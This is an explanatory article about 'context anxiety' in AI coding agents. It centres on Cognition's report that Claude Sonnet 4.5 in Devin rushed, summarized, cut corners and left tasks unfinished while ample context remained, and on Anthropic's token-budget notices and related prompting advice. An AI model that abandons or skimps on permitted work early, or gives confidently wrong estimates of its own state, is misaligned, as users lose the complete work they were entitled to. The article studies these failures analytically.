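# Context anxiety and token-budget notices in AI agents

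## Context windows and how an agent can tell how much room is left

An AI agent shows context anxiety when it hurries, summarizes its work or stops early because it seems to be running out of room for text, often while plenty remains. The name dates from September 2025, when the software company Cognition used it to describe the behaviour of its coding agent Devin after rebuilding it around Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Judging whether an agent really was short of room requires knowing what the room consists of, who sets its size, and how much of this information reaches the model.

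### Tokens, windows and the agent loop

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each token is a number that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English per token. Different models split the same text differently, and a translation can have a very different token count from the original, so the length of a text on the page is only a rough guide to its length in tokens.

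The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. For Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this includes the developer's standing instructions, every message so far, documents and images, tool descriptions, and the answer itself, along with any reasoning the model writes before it. Newer Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens and older ones 200,000. A separate limit caps the length of a single response, and it is 128,000 tokens on the models with the larger window. If the input alone exceeds the context window, the request fails with an error. If the input fits but the response fills the remaining space, recent models stop writing at that point.

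An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. In Codex, the OpenAI coding agent that Bolin describes, the user's request goes into a prompt, and the model outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The surrounding software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each result makes the prompt longer.

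The harness is the software around the model. It runs the tools, feeds back the results and manages the context. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also includes guardrails in the harness. When the window fills, most harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a set threshold. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes compaction in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code has the model write a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, then adds back the five most recently used files. In a context reset, the harness instead clears the window and starts a fresh agent from a written handoff.

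### Six quantities

It is easy to run six quantities together when asking how much room an agent has left.

The harness can enforce a limit well below the model's maximum context window. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of 500,000 tokens in the chat product and 1 million in Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 5 in the Cowork product has the full million but compacts at 500,000. Researchers also set low limits on purpose. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) held agents to as little as 8,000 tokens to imitate the limited space of much longer tasks.

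"Tokens used so far" can mean the number of tokens in the window now, which drops after a compaction, or the total the model has processed since the task began, which only rises. The room left depends on the first number. The Claude API returns an exact usage count to the harness with every response, but the model sees that count only if something writes it into the prompt.

This kind of text is a budget notice, and the number in it is the stated budget, which may differ from any enforced limit. For example, Anthropic lets developers set a task budget, an advisory token allowance for a whole task, and the model sees a countdown of what remains. The sample request in Anthropic's *Task budgets* sets an allowance of 64,000 tokens for the task and an enforced limit of 128,000 output tokens for each response.

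A model's estimate of how many tokens remain may be based on a token-budget notice, the length of the conversation, or very little evidence. The agent has to compare that estimate with the number of tokens the task still needs, which nobody knows for certain until the work is done. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of budget awareness in agents, asks agents to forecast this need. Given the total allowance and the usage so far, the agent must say whether the task can still finish and, if so, give lower and upper bounds on the tokens it will take. An agent that overestimates the tokens needed will give up with ample room left. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) attributes context anxiety partly to this mistake.

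Suppose an agent is rewriting an old billing program in a new programming language. The developer wrote its token-budget notice for an earlier model with a smaller context window and never updated it. The notice appears only once, at the start, so the model has to guess how many tokens it has used since.

| Quantity | In the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model's maximum window | 1,000,000 | The model's design |
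| Limit the harness enforces | 500,000 | A setting in the harness |
| Tokens used so far | 180,000 | The usage count returned to the harness |
| Stated budget | 200,000 | The notice in the prompt |
| Model's own estimate of what remains | 60,000 | The stated 200,000 minus a guess of 140,000 used |
| Tokens the task still needs | 90,000 | Known only afterwards |

The agent has 320,000 tokens left, which is the enforced limit minus the tokens used. The rest of the job needs 90,000, so it fits with 230,000 to spare. According to the notice, only 20,000 remain. The model's guess of 60,000 matches neither figure. Both the notice's figure and the guess are below 90,000, so an agent acting on either would cut the job short. Devoto and colleagues use the term context pressure for the ratio of what a task needs to what the window holds. A task does not fit if this ratio is above 1. The whole billing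 job takes 270,000 tokens, so the pressure is 0.54 against the enforced limit and 1.35 against the stated budget.

### How a model could come to act as if space were short

Software outside the model enforces the limit, so the limit cannot affect the model's choices before the cut-off unless something in the prompt reveals it. An agent that acts as if space were short must therefore be responding to its prompt or to habits from its training.

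An agent may be able to read how much room is left from a figure it is given. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, receive budget notices automatically, so they don't have to guess. But even a correct figure may cause trouble. Notes on the wiki jc-aiwiki about prompting Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, advise developers not to show the model how many tokens remain and, if the harness must show them, to add an assurance that there is ample context. This advice suggests that seeing the number can be enough to make a model stop early.

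Without a token count, a model may guess from the visible length of the conversation, but models do this poorly. *Context Language Models* (2026), by Shao and colleagues, reports a trial in which models estimated the number of tokens in prompts of various lengths. On longer prompts, the estimates clustered at a few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400, perhaps reflecting token counts in the training data. Inserting a true count partway through the prompt improved the estimates, especially when it was close to the point where the model had to answer. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark of token-level skills, also found that most models count tokens much less accurately as texts grow, though its texts were far shorter than an agent's history.

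Poor counting alone does not explain why agents stop early. A model that estimates a 100,000-token conversation at 10,000 tokens would tend to overestimate how much room it has left. To stop early, it would also have to underestimate the size of its context window or overestimate the remaining work. In addition, both studies asked models directly for a number, and an agent in the middle of a coding task may never make such an estimate.

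Training may also have taught the model to finish early regardless of its estimate of the room left. Devoto and colleagues raise this possibility for Kimi K3, whose developers penalized overly long runs during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards some outcomes and penalizes others. Devoto and colleagues did not test the idea. If it is right, the model could finish early without estimating the room left, and better budget notices would not necessarily help.

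### What counts as context anxiety

Sources define context anxiety differently. In an engineering post on harnesses for long-running applications, Anthropic applies the term to models that wrap up prematurely as they near what they "believe is their context limit". Igbinedion and colleagues use it for a model's worry that it cannot solve a task within its token limits, even though it has enough tokens. Devoto and colleagues use it for an agent compacting its context more aggressively than necessary while space remains, even if the agent still completes the task.

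A working definition of context anxiety that fits most cases is hurrying, summarizing or stopping early because context seems to be running out, when there is actually enough room left to finish the work. The word "anxiety" describes a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. The impression that context is running out can come from a figure in the prompt or from a guess. The definition excludes a trained habit of brevity, which looks the same from outside but can occur even when context doesn't seem to be running out. Devoto and colleagues' definition includes that habit, so their results may count cases that this one excludes.

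The condition about the room actually left excludes sensible wrapping up. An agent with 5,000 tokens left and a half-edited file should save its work, and a sample prompt in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a warning against running out of context "with significant uncommitted work". But if the harness will compact the history into a summary and carry on, reaching the limit does not end the task, and stopping there is a mistake. A model can't know about the compaction unless the prompt mentions it, so Anthropic recommends mentioning it. Otherwise, according to the same guide, Claude may try to wrap up its work near the limit. That choice would be reasonable given what the agent knows, and the fault would be in the prompt.

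Context rot is a different problem, a real loss of accuracy and recall as a context grows longer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found them less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Anthropic attributes this partly to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, which relates every token to every other. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² such pairs, so 1,000 tokens make a million pairs and 100,000 make ten billion. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. The decline is gradual, with no sudden drop at the window's limit.

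Context rot depends on how much the window already holds, while context anxiety depends on how much room seems to be left. An agent with 300,000 tokens in a window of 1 million can suffer from rot with 700,000 still free. Rot typically causes forgotten instructions and misremembered files, while anxiety typically causes an agent to stop too soon, even though the work it has done is sound. Both appear late in long runs, so an observer can easily mistake one for the other. A remedy that works does not always show which problem the agent had. Anthropic reports, for example, that a context reset addresses both.

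Some late failures have other causes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps with an ordinary, a compressed or a padded context. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36 percent with an ordinary context and about 33 percent with a padded one, a difference well within chance. With a compressed context, they fell faster, by half. Padding lowered scores throughout, but the decline over the course of a task followed the number of dependent steps.

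### Changing one figure at a time

A single run is not enough to tell which quantity an agent responds to, because they all change together. As the run goes on, the number of tokens used rises, while the room left, any accurate countdown of it, and any sound estimate of it based on length so far all fall. An agent that starts to hurry near the end could be responding to any of these.

An experimenter can test whether the agent's behaviour depends on the stated budget or the true limit by changing one and keeping the other fixed. In the billing example, the experimenter could raise the notice from 200,000 tokens to 1 million and leave the harness's limit at 500,000. If the agent now finishes the job, the lower stated budget was what had stopped it. Or the experimenter could keep the notice at 200,000 and lower the enforced limit from 500,000 to 250,000. This reduces the real room from 320,000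 to 70,000, less than the 90,000 the job needs. If the agent behaves exactly as before, the true limit was not affecting its behaviour. If the behaviour does appear to follow the true limit, the experimenter should look for text in the prompt that revealed it.

According to fischerafael's blog post *The model that learned to worry*, Cognition's remedy was to enable a context window of 1 million tokens but cap actual use at 200,000, and the anxious behaviour disappeared.

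Sometimes neither change will make a difference, which leaves the model's own guess and the trained habit as possible explanations. An experimenter can separate them by lengthening or shortening the visible history while keeping the task, the notice and the limit the same. This should affect a guess based on length but not a fixed habit of finishing early. A longer history also brings more context rot, so the experimenter has to check whether the agent stopped sooner or merely did worse.

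## Cognition's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried inside Devin

Cognition's agent Devin plans software work, carries it out, checks the result and tries again. On 29 September 2025, the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition released a version of Devin rebuilt around the new model and published a post about the work, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5: Lessons and Challenges*. Cognition rebuilt Devin instead of putting the model into the old harness because its engineers found that the model's habits broke their assumptions about how to design an agent. They named one of those habits context anxiety.

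### What the engineers saw

As Sonnet 4.5 approached what it took to be the end of its context window, it began to summarize its progress without being asked and made quicker decisions to finish its tasks. Nolan's (2025) Fortune report, *‘I think you’re testing me’*, adds that Cognition's engineers saw it cut corners or leave tasks unfinished even when ample room remained. Only the shortcuts it took with ample room left are context anxiety in the working sense given earlier.

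The engineers also wrote that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and that its wrong estimates were very precise. Nolan quotes no actual estimate, but a hypothetical example would be a model estimating 21,340 tokens when it has 50,000 left. This precision is weak evidence that the model measured anything, because a language model can write an exact number as easily as a round one.

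Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much room it had left, which is odd because the undercounting that Shao and colleagues found would make a model overestimate it. Anthropic was also supplying the model with running token counts, a feature it advertised at launch as "built-in context awareness". Sonnet 4.5 may have misread a count, used an old one or made one up. Determining which happened would require the prompts that preceded the estimates, and Cognition did not publish them.

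fischerafael compares the low estimates to human anxiety, which evolved to fire early because missing a real threat costs more than a false alarm. An agent could face a similar imbalance if hitting the limit destroys unsaved work. That would make a cautious bias useful, but it is no evidence that Anthropic's training rewarded one.

Cognition also noticed that Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes and summaries to files as a memory outside its context window, and did so more near the end of the window. When the engineers told Devin to rely on these notes, they found them useful in some cases but less effective than Devin's existing memory systems. Early summarizing can therefore do harm even when the agent continues the task, because it leaves the agent with a less complete record than necessary.

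In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, a thread posted the same day, Kellogg (2025) guessed that Anthropic had trained the habits of its own coding agent, Claude Code, into the model. He connected the model's tendency to summarize with the way Claude Code compacts long histories, and its note files with the way an agent and its helper agents can pass information to each other. He had no inside evidence. His guess is compatible with Cognition's account, because a routine learned in training could still depend on how full the context window seemed.

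### One million tokens available, 200,000 in use

Sonnet 4.5 normally had a window of 200,000 tokens, but Anthropic also offered a window of 1 million tokens in beta. The beta had begun in August 2025 with the previous model, Sonnet 4. Willison (2025) noted at the time that it was open only to developers with custom rate limits and those in Anthropic's "tier 4", who had bought at least $400 in credits. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* lists the same two groups for Sonnet 4.5.

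To remedy this, Cognition had Devin's harness turn on the beta by adding a header, which is metadata sent with a request but outside the prompt. Anthropic's servers would then accept up to 1 million tokens, but the harness kept its own count and capped usage at 200,000, the old maximum. The engineers reported that the model then thought it had plenty of room, behaved normally and stopped taking shortcuts.

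Suppose Devin has used 150,000 tokens. It can use 50,000 more with or without the beta, but 150,000 is 75 percent of the standard window and only 15 percent of the larger one. The same calculation at other points in a run gives the following results.

| Tokens used | Room left under the cap | Share of a 200,000 window | Share of a 1,000,000 window | Room that seems left in the larger window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
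| 50,000 | 150,000 | 25% | 5% | 950,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% | 10% | 900,000 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 75% | 15% | 850,000 |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 95% | 19% | 810,000 |

Usage never passes 20 percent of the larger window, so a habit that starts when the window seems, for example, 70 percent full would never start.

The remedy improved the model's behaviour while making its estimate of the remaining tokens less accurate. For example, if a model without the beta has used 150,000 tokens and thinks it has 20,000 left when it has 50,000, it is wrong by 30,000. With the beta on, a model that believes it can use the whole of the larger window thinks it has 850,000 left and is wrong by 800,000. The remedy could work even if the model kept underestimating. If it still estimated only two-fifths of the apparent space, as in the first case, it would think it had 340,000 tokens left, which is still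 far more than it can use.

The drawback is that nothing now prompts the model to save its work and wrap up when it should, even at 195,000 tokens. The harness therefore has to step in, for example by compacting the history. Cognition's engineers wrote that when planning token budgets, they now had to consider when the model would summarize on its own and when they would need to intervene.

Cost is one likely reason not to let Devin use the whole million tokens, though Cognition did not give it. For Sonnet 4, Willison listed a price of $6 per million input tokens once a prompt passed 200,000, double the ordinary $3. At those rates a prompt of 150,000 tokens costs 45 cents, while one of 250,000 costs $1.50 instead of the 75 cents it would cost at the ordinary rate. An agent sends its growing history back to the model after every tool call, so the difference adds up over a long run, though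 discounts for repeated text reduce it. Context rot is another reason to keep the history short.

### Whether the belief caused the hurry

If Devin had the same 200,000 tokens to work with before and after the change, the space actually left cannot explain the difference. Context rot cannot explain it either, at least in any simple way, because a history of 150,000 tokens is equally long in either window. A fixed habit of finishing early should have persisted after the change. The apparent size of the window did change, and fischerafael concludes that misleading the model about its remaining space was enough to stop it from hurrying.

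That conclusion is stronger than the published evidence. Cognition gave no number of trials and no rate of hurried runs with or without the beta. Marcu (2025) wrote in the companion announcement, *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, that the company had been testing the model "over the past few days". A short trial can miss an intermittent fault. If the agent hurried in 30 percent of long runs, five runs in a row would look normal by chance about 17 percent of the time, and ten in a row about 3 percent. Cognition may have watched hundreds of runs or only a handful. The engineers who judged the behaviour normal also knew which setting was on.

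It is also unclear how switching on the beta affected the model, because the header lies outside the prompt. The change most likely reached the model through Anthropic's automatic token notice, if the total in it rose from 200,000 to 1 million. In that case Cognition had changed the stated budget, and the model may have followed that figure, with its own faulty estimates having little effect.

Or the beta may have changed something else, such as the machines or settings Anthropic used to run the model. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026), an incident report covering about an hour on 10 January, is a faint hint of separate handling, because its title singles out the long-context version of the model. Separate handling of long requests would not mean that the model itself behaved differently, but Cognition's comparison cannot rule out this explanation.

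A fuller test would keep the cap at 200,000 tokens and vary the header and the notice independently, covering all four combinations of beta on or off and a notice of 200,000 or 1 million tokens. If the hurrying changed with the notice regardless of the header, that would point to the stated budget, whereas a change with the header would point to something in how Anthropic ran the beta.

Even then, the model's estimates might be a symptom of the hurry instead of its cause. A model already inclined to finish could produce a low number to justify stopping. One check would be whether the runs with the lowest estimates also stopped earliest, but Cognition released no such data. Its report makes it likely that the apparent size of the window affected the model's behaviour in Devin, but doesn't establish whether the model was relying on a number in its prompt or on its own mistaken estimate of the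 space left.

### Devin's overall gains are separate evidence

Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, credited Sonnet 4.5 with raising Devin's planning performance by 18 percent and its end-to-end evaluation scores by 12 percent, the biggest jump since Claude Sonnet 3.6. Cognition also advertised the new Devin as more than twice as fast as the old one, which it kept available for users who preferred it. These launch figures do not measure the effect of the remedy.

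These figures compare one combination of model and harness with another. Sonnet 4.5 was a stronger model, it ran several commands at once where earlier models had worked one step at a time, and the engineers had redesigned the software around it. Any of these could account for the gains, so the figures don't show how much the remedy helped. To measure its effect, Cognition would have needed to run the new Devin on the same tasks with the one-million-token beta on and off, and report how often it left work unfinished.

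Cognition had reason to distrust benchmark scores. Its engineers had watched models "ace a benchmark and then fall apart" when they tried to use them, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cognition's later use of Claude Fable 5. A model's average score over many tasks can rise even if it still ends the longest ones too soon.

### What other developers reported

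Zencoder, which also builds coding agents, was much more positive about the same model. Its *Sonnet 4.5 Review* praises the model's "intelligent token management" and its tracking of a task across several context windows. Zencoder's testers found the model 20 to 25 percent faster than Sonnet 4 and so steady on long jobs that they hesitated to interrupt it. They don't mention it rushing near the context limit. They found it more likely to stop and ask for clarification, which they mostly welcomed because it raised questions they had not considered.

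Zencoder's review shows that a team could use Sonnet 4.5 for long tasks without finding context anxiety important enough to mention. It does not show that the behaviour was absent, because it gives no count of long runs or incomplete tasks, and Zencoder was selling access to the model. The harness may explain the difference from Cognition's report. An agent that records its plan in files and commits its work after each task, as Zencoder recommends, loses less when a model wraps up early, and its users may not notice. Sholto Douglas also wrote at launch that he now trusted the model to run for much longer, but he worked for Anthropic, which developed it.

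Ordinary haste could be mistaken for context anxiety, as one Claude Code user's experience shows. Soon after the launch, the developer asked Sonnet 4.5 to add a search feature to an application of about 200,000 lines. It finished in about three minutes, but the code was broken and had no tests, which the project's rules required. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex took about 20 minutes on the same request and delivered a working feature. A second attempt with Sonnet 4.5 took about four minutes and also failed. The model had certainly skipped required work, but a three-minute job is unlikely to have come near the end of the context window, and the developer did not report that the model mentioned running out of space.

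The harness alone can also produce the symptom. In *Available context for many models being truncated*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that it showed a window of 175,000 tokens for Sonnet 4.5 instead of 200,000. The editor usually summarized the conversation once usage reached 87 to 90 percent. If those percentages refer to the smaller window, the summary came at roughly 152,000 to 158,000 tokens. Someone who assumed the full 200,000 would think more than 40,000 tokens were left and might well blame the model for the early summary, although Cursor's software set the threshold.

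Sudden stops can also have other causes. The Cursor user who posted *Claude 4.5 Sonnet not Continuing and Abruptly Quitting* was building a modification for the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV when the model searched for files that did not exist and then quit. The user wondered whether an outside tool connected to the agent had caused the problem. Without a record of the tokens used and what the model wrote before it quit, there is no good reason to count this case as context anxiety.

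Outside coding, a user posting as Mimi compared the model to a therapist clumsily trying to tie up messy emotions in the last five minutes of a session. Mimi suspected that this behavior came from the model's awareness of context length together with its training on mental-health safety. The comparison fits Cognition's description well, but Mimi had no way to separate the two possible causes.

These accounts give little independent support to Cognition's claim. The accounts of coding failures lack the detail needed to connect them to the context window, and the favourable ones come from companies with a stake in the model. Cognition's report is the most specific because it describes the behaviour, a change that seemed to stop it, and the mistaken estimates.

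People soon applied the term "context anxiety" to other problems, which makes later reports harder to compare. PromptLayer's glossary entry *Context anxiety* uses it for context rot, in which a model misses details and follows instructions less reliably as the prompt fills the window. Igbinedion and colleagues describe it as "premature self-doubt", which can occur well before the window is full. A developer who complains of context anxiety may therefore mean that a model forgets, doubts itself or hurries, and a larger apparent window is a plausible remedy for only some of these problems.

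### The end of the one-million-token beta

Cognition's original remedy no longer works on Anthropic's platform. On 30 April 2026, Anthropic retired the 1M context beta for Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the beta header now has no effect on these models, and requests over 200,000 tokens return an error. The developers of the code editor Zed had removed the header a month earlier, in a change called *Remove deprecated 1M context beta header for Sonnet 4.5*. They left a copy in the code for Amazon's Bedrock cloud service and noted that it might need its own cleanup.

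A developer who had copied Cognition's arrangement could easily have missed the change. A harness that still sends the header and caps usage at 200,000 tokens never makes a request large enough to trigger the error. Its requests go through as before, but the model now has the standard window. If the larger window had kept the model from hurrying, the hurrying could return without any error being logged.

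Newer Claude models have the larger window as standard, so a developer can recreate the arrangement without a beta by setting a lower cap in the harness. Anthropic does something similar in its Cowork product.

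## The token-budget notices Anthropic put in Claude's prompt

Sonnet 4.5 launched with a feature that Anthropic calls context awareness, which gives the model its total token budget and then an updated count of the tokens remaining after each tool call. According to Fortune (2025), Cognition called Sonnet 4.5 the first AI model to be aware of its own context window, and said that this awareness changed how it acted. The notices were meant to stop models from quitting early, yet the best-known report of early quitting concerns a model that received them.

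### What the notices contain

A budget notice is a short text between XML-style tags, which are paired labels that mark where the text begins and ends. The `budget:token_budget` tag contains only the total, for example 200000. After each tool call, a `system_warning` tag contains the tokens used, the total and the remainder. Anthropic's documentation from late October 2025 gives the example "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining".

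The standard total was 200,000 tokens, with 500,000 for enterprise customers of the Claude.ai chat product and 1 million for organizations in the long-context beta. Anthropic's servers insert the tags, and developers can't edit the total. According to a version of the documentation from the end of June 2026, Anthropic puts the total in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top) of every request. In the October 2025 version, the total appears at the start of a conversation. These may be the same in practice, since a harness normally resends the whole conversation with each request.

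The word "warning" in the second tag is an odd choice for a routine update that appears even when four-fifths of the window is free. A model that has read a lot of software output might associate the word with trouble and react to the label as well as the number. This is a guess that only Anthropic could test properly, because its servers write the tag.

The count includes images. Reasoning follows a more complicated rule. On Sonnet 4.5, the model's reasoning counts while it is working through a series of tool calls, but the API drops that reasoning once the user sends a new message. Anthropic gives the calculation as

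context used = (input tokens − earlier reasoning tokens) + tokens in the current turn.

If a conversation has reached 150,000 tokens and 30,000 of them are old reasoning that gets dropped, the next turn starts from about 120,000 tokens plus the new message. The space left in the context window can therefore grow without compaction. Prompt caching makes repeated text cheaper to process but doesn't free any space, because cached text takes up as much of the window as other text.

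### Why Anthropic added them

Anthropic says it trained Claude to use the count so that it would keep working until the very end instead of guessing how many tokens remained. It compares a model without the count to a contestant on a cooking show with no clock. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5* says the updates help "prevent premature task abandonment".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released that October, traces the problem to training. As models became more capable, their attempts at agent tasks during reinforcement learning reached the end of the context window more often. Anthropic therefore trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the window it had used. The model learned to wrap up when the limit was near and to keep reasoning when it was further away. Anthropic found that this reduced agentic "laziness", its term for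 stopping too soon, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners.

The notices were probably meant to let Claude work normally for most of the context window and be careful near the end. The system card does not describe the rewards, but suppose an attempt gets no reward if it hits the limit before producing an answer. Without a token count, the model could guard against this only by finishing early in general, even on attempts with plenty of room.

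It is unclear how much the notices helped. Anthropic credits them "along with others", meaning other changes to training, and gives no figures for the effect of any of them. This account is about Haiku 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic says only that it trained the model to use the count.

The system card makes clear that Anthropic trained a model to wrap up near the stated limit, which matters for Cognition's report. During training, an attempt could not continue past the end of the context window. In a harness that compacts the history, the agent can continue past that point, so the same habit makes it stop unnecessarily.

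### Which models receive them

Anthropic's main guide to context windows has named four models at one time or another, but its list has changed.

| Version of the guide | Models listed | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million |
| June 2026, before Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 1 million, or 200,000 on models with the smaller window |
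| End of June 2026 | Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 1 million for Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, 200,000 for the other two |
| October 2026 | The same four | The same |
| Late November 2026 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 200,000 |

In the October 2026 version, Anthropic still listed all four models and named newer ones, such as Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, that receive no automatic notices. About a month later, Anthropic wrote that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 received the notices. It didn't explain why it had dropped Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 from the list. Either Anthropic stopped sending notices to those two models that autumn, or it corrected a list that was already wrong. By December 2026, Anthropic had retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, leaving Haiku 4.5 as the only model there that still gets the notices. Cloud partners set their own retirement dates.

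In a December 2025 version of *What's new in Claude 4.5*, Anthropic listed six models with context awareness, including four that no version of the main guide includes: Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. This is probably a mistake. The same six names appear on that page under two unrelated features, so a writer may have copied the line. If Sonnet 4 had received identical notices and shown no tendency to hurry, the notices alone could not explain what Cognition saw in its successor.

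### The count over five tool calls

Suppose an agent running on Sonnet 4.5 has to fix a rounding error in a payroll program. The figures below are invented and leave out the few tokens the notices take up. The instructions, tool descriptions and request come to 12,000 tokens, and the stated total is 200,000.

| Tool call | Tokens the model writes | Tokens in the result | Line the model then receives |
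|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the project guide | 1,000 | 7,000 | Token usage: 20000/200000; 180000 remaining |
| 2. Open the source files | 2,000 | 43,000 | Token usage: 65000/200000; 135000 remaining |
| 3. Run all the tests | 3,000 | 52,000 | Token usage: 120000/200000; 80000 remaining |
| 4. Rewrite the faulty file | 9,000 | 1,000 | Token usage: 130000/200000; 70000 remaining |
| 5. Check sample payslips | 2,000 | 28,000 | Token usage: 160000/200000; 40000 remaining |

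The countdown is uneven. Running the tests uses 55,000 tokens, because the test program prints a long log, while the repair uses 10,000. An agent can't tell how long a log will be until it arrives, so the remaining budget may drop sharply in a single step.

The count is also slightly out of date whenever the model is writing, so it overstates how many tokens remain. While it rewrites the faulty file, the latest notice still shows 80,000 tokens remaining, although the true figure has fallen to 71,000 by the time the model finishes.

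The count also doesn't predict how many tokens the remaining work will need. The five calls used 148,000 tokens, an average of 29,600 each. At that rate, the remaining 40,000 would cover only one more call. But if only four small edits are left, at 5,000 tokens each, the job needs just 20,000. An agent that extrapolates from the average would stop even though its count was correct and it had enough tokens to finish.

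### When a correct count misleads

The notice is based on the model's context window, but the harness may set a different limit. If the payroll agent's harness cuts off every run at 170,000 tokens, the agent has 10,000 left after the fifth call, though the notice shows 40,000. The agent may then start a step it cannot finish. Cognition deliberately created such a gap in its remedy, using a far larger window than the harness would let the model use.

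With compaction, the notice misleads in the opposite direction, understating how much work the agent can still do. Suppose the harness summarizes the history at 165,000 tokens and the summary takes up 25,000. The payroll agent is 5,000 tokens short of that point, after which it will have 175,000 free. If its remaining work needs 60,000, the notice makes the job look impossible when the agent has ample room to finish. Claude Code works roughly like this, and according to Anthropic, its users rarely reach a hard limit.

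A harness can also make room by deleting old tool results, which Anthropic calls context editing. In the payroll run, the 52,000-token test log is of little use once the agent has found the fault. Deleting it would cut usage from 160,000 tokens to 108,000 and leave 92,000 free. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that in a 100-turn web search trial, context editing cut token use by 84 percent and let agents complete work that would otherwise have failed for lack of context. An agent that stopped the first time its remaining budget looked low would have quit just before the harness made more room.

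If the work will continue in a new context window, the remaining 40,000 tokens only have to cover the current step and a record that the next session can continue from. Anthropic suggests keeping test results in a structured file, progress in plain notes, and checkpoints in the version-control system Git. Those records might take 3,000 tokens, so the payroll agent has enough left.

### What Anthropic tells developers to write

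Anthropic knew early on that the token count was not enough by itself. Its October 2025 prompting guide includes a paragraph for developers to add to the prompt if their harness compacts the context or saves it to files. With this paragraph, developers tell the model that compaction will let it continue indefinitely, so it should "not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns". They also tell it to save its progress before the context window refreshes, and never to stop a task artificially early "regardless of the context remaining".

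This advice is sensible for a harness that compacts. It adds the one fact missing from the notice, which is what happens at the limit. But a developer who pastes the paragraph into a harness without compaction is falsely telling the model that its context will be compacted. The payroll agent would keep working as its remaining tokens fell below 40,000 and then 10,000, and it would lose any unsaved work when generation stopped. The instruction to continue regardless of context is also too broad, since an agent about to hit a real limit should stop and save its work.

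The same guide's sample prompt for very long tasks, which includes the warning about uncommitted work, encourages the model to use all of its context. Under the two prompts, a model nearing the end of its context should save its work and carry on if it has compaction, and otherwise leave itself enough room to finish cleanly. Anthropic kept both samples in its guide in December 2026, although by then it named only two models with automatic notices. The advice can still apply to other models, because a harness may show them a countdown of its own.

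Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in rare cases, during very long sessions, the model suggests a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or trims its own work. The most common trigger is a harness that shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens, so the guide advises hiding the numbers where possible.

In 2025, Anthropic presented a visible token count as a way to prevent early stopping, but in 2026 it identified a visible count as the usual trigger. Both positions can be right. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to work with its own notices, whereas the countdowns in the Fable 5 guide come from developers' harnesses and may not resemble anything in that model's training. A count could also lengthen the average run while causing some long runs to end too soon. Neither guide includes the data needed to check this, which is the rate of early stopping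 with and without a count.

### How the larger window changed the notice

The October 2025 documentation helps explain how Cognition's beta header, which lies outside the prompt, could have affected the model. Anthropic lists a stated budget of 1 million tokens for organizations with the beta, so the header would have changed the text the model read. In a June 2026 version, Anthropic gives the example of a model that has used 35,000 of 1,000,000 tokens and has 965,000 remaining.

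In the payroll run, the line after the fifth call would have become "Token usage: 160000/1000000; 840000 remaining". The system card for Haiku 4.5 describes a model that keeps working when the limit is far away, as it would be here. If Sonnet 4.5 learned to do the same, its calmer behaviour under the beta is about what one would expect. Developers could not write the tag themselves, so the header was also a practical way for Cognition to change the number.

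This makes the stated budget the most plausible explanation for how the remedy worked, but doesn't prove it. The documentation dates from about a month after Cognition's post, and Cognition worked with the model before launch, when the notices may have had a different form. The explanation also doesn't account for the low estimates.

### Why a model with a count might still guess low

If the notices were working, Sonnet 4.5 could have copied its remaining token count from the latest one instead of underestimating it. There are several possible explanations for the underestimates, but none has direct evidence from Devin's runs.

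One possible explanation is that the notices were absent or incomplete during early access, when Cognition made at least some of its observations. A model trained to expect a count might well invent a precise one if none arrived. But a complete absence of notices would not easily explain how the beta header reduced its context anxiety. Incomplete notices fit better. If the model received the total but no updates after tool calls, it would have the correct limit, whether 200,000 or 1 million tokens, but would have to guess how many it had used. That would explain both the wrong estimates and why the remedy worked, although nothing published shows that early access worked this way.

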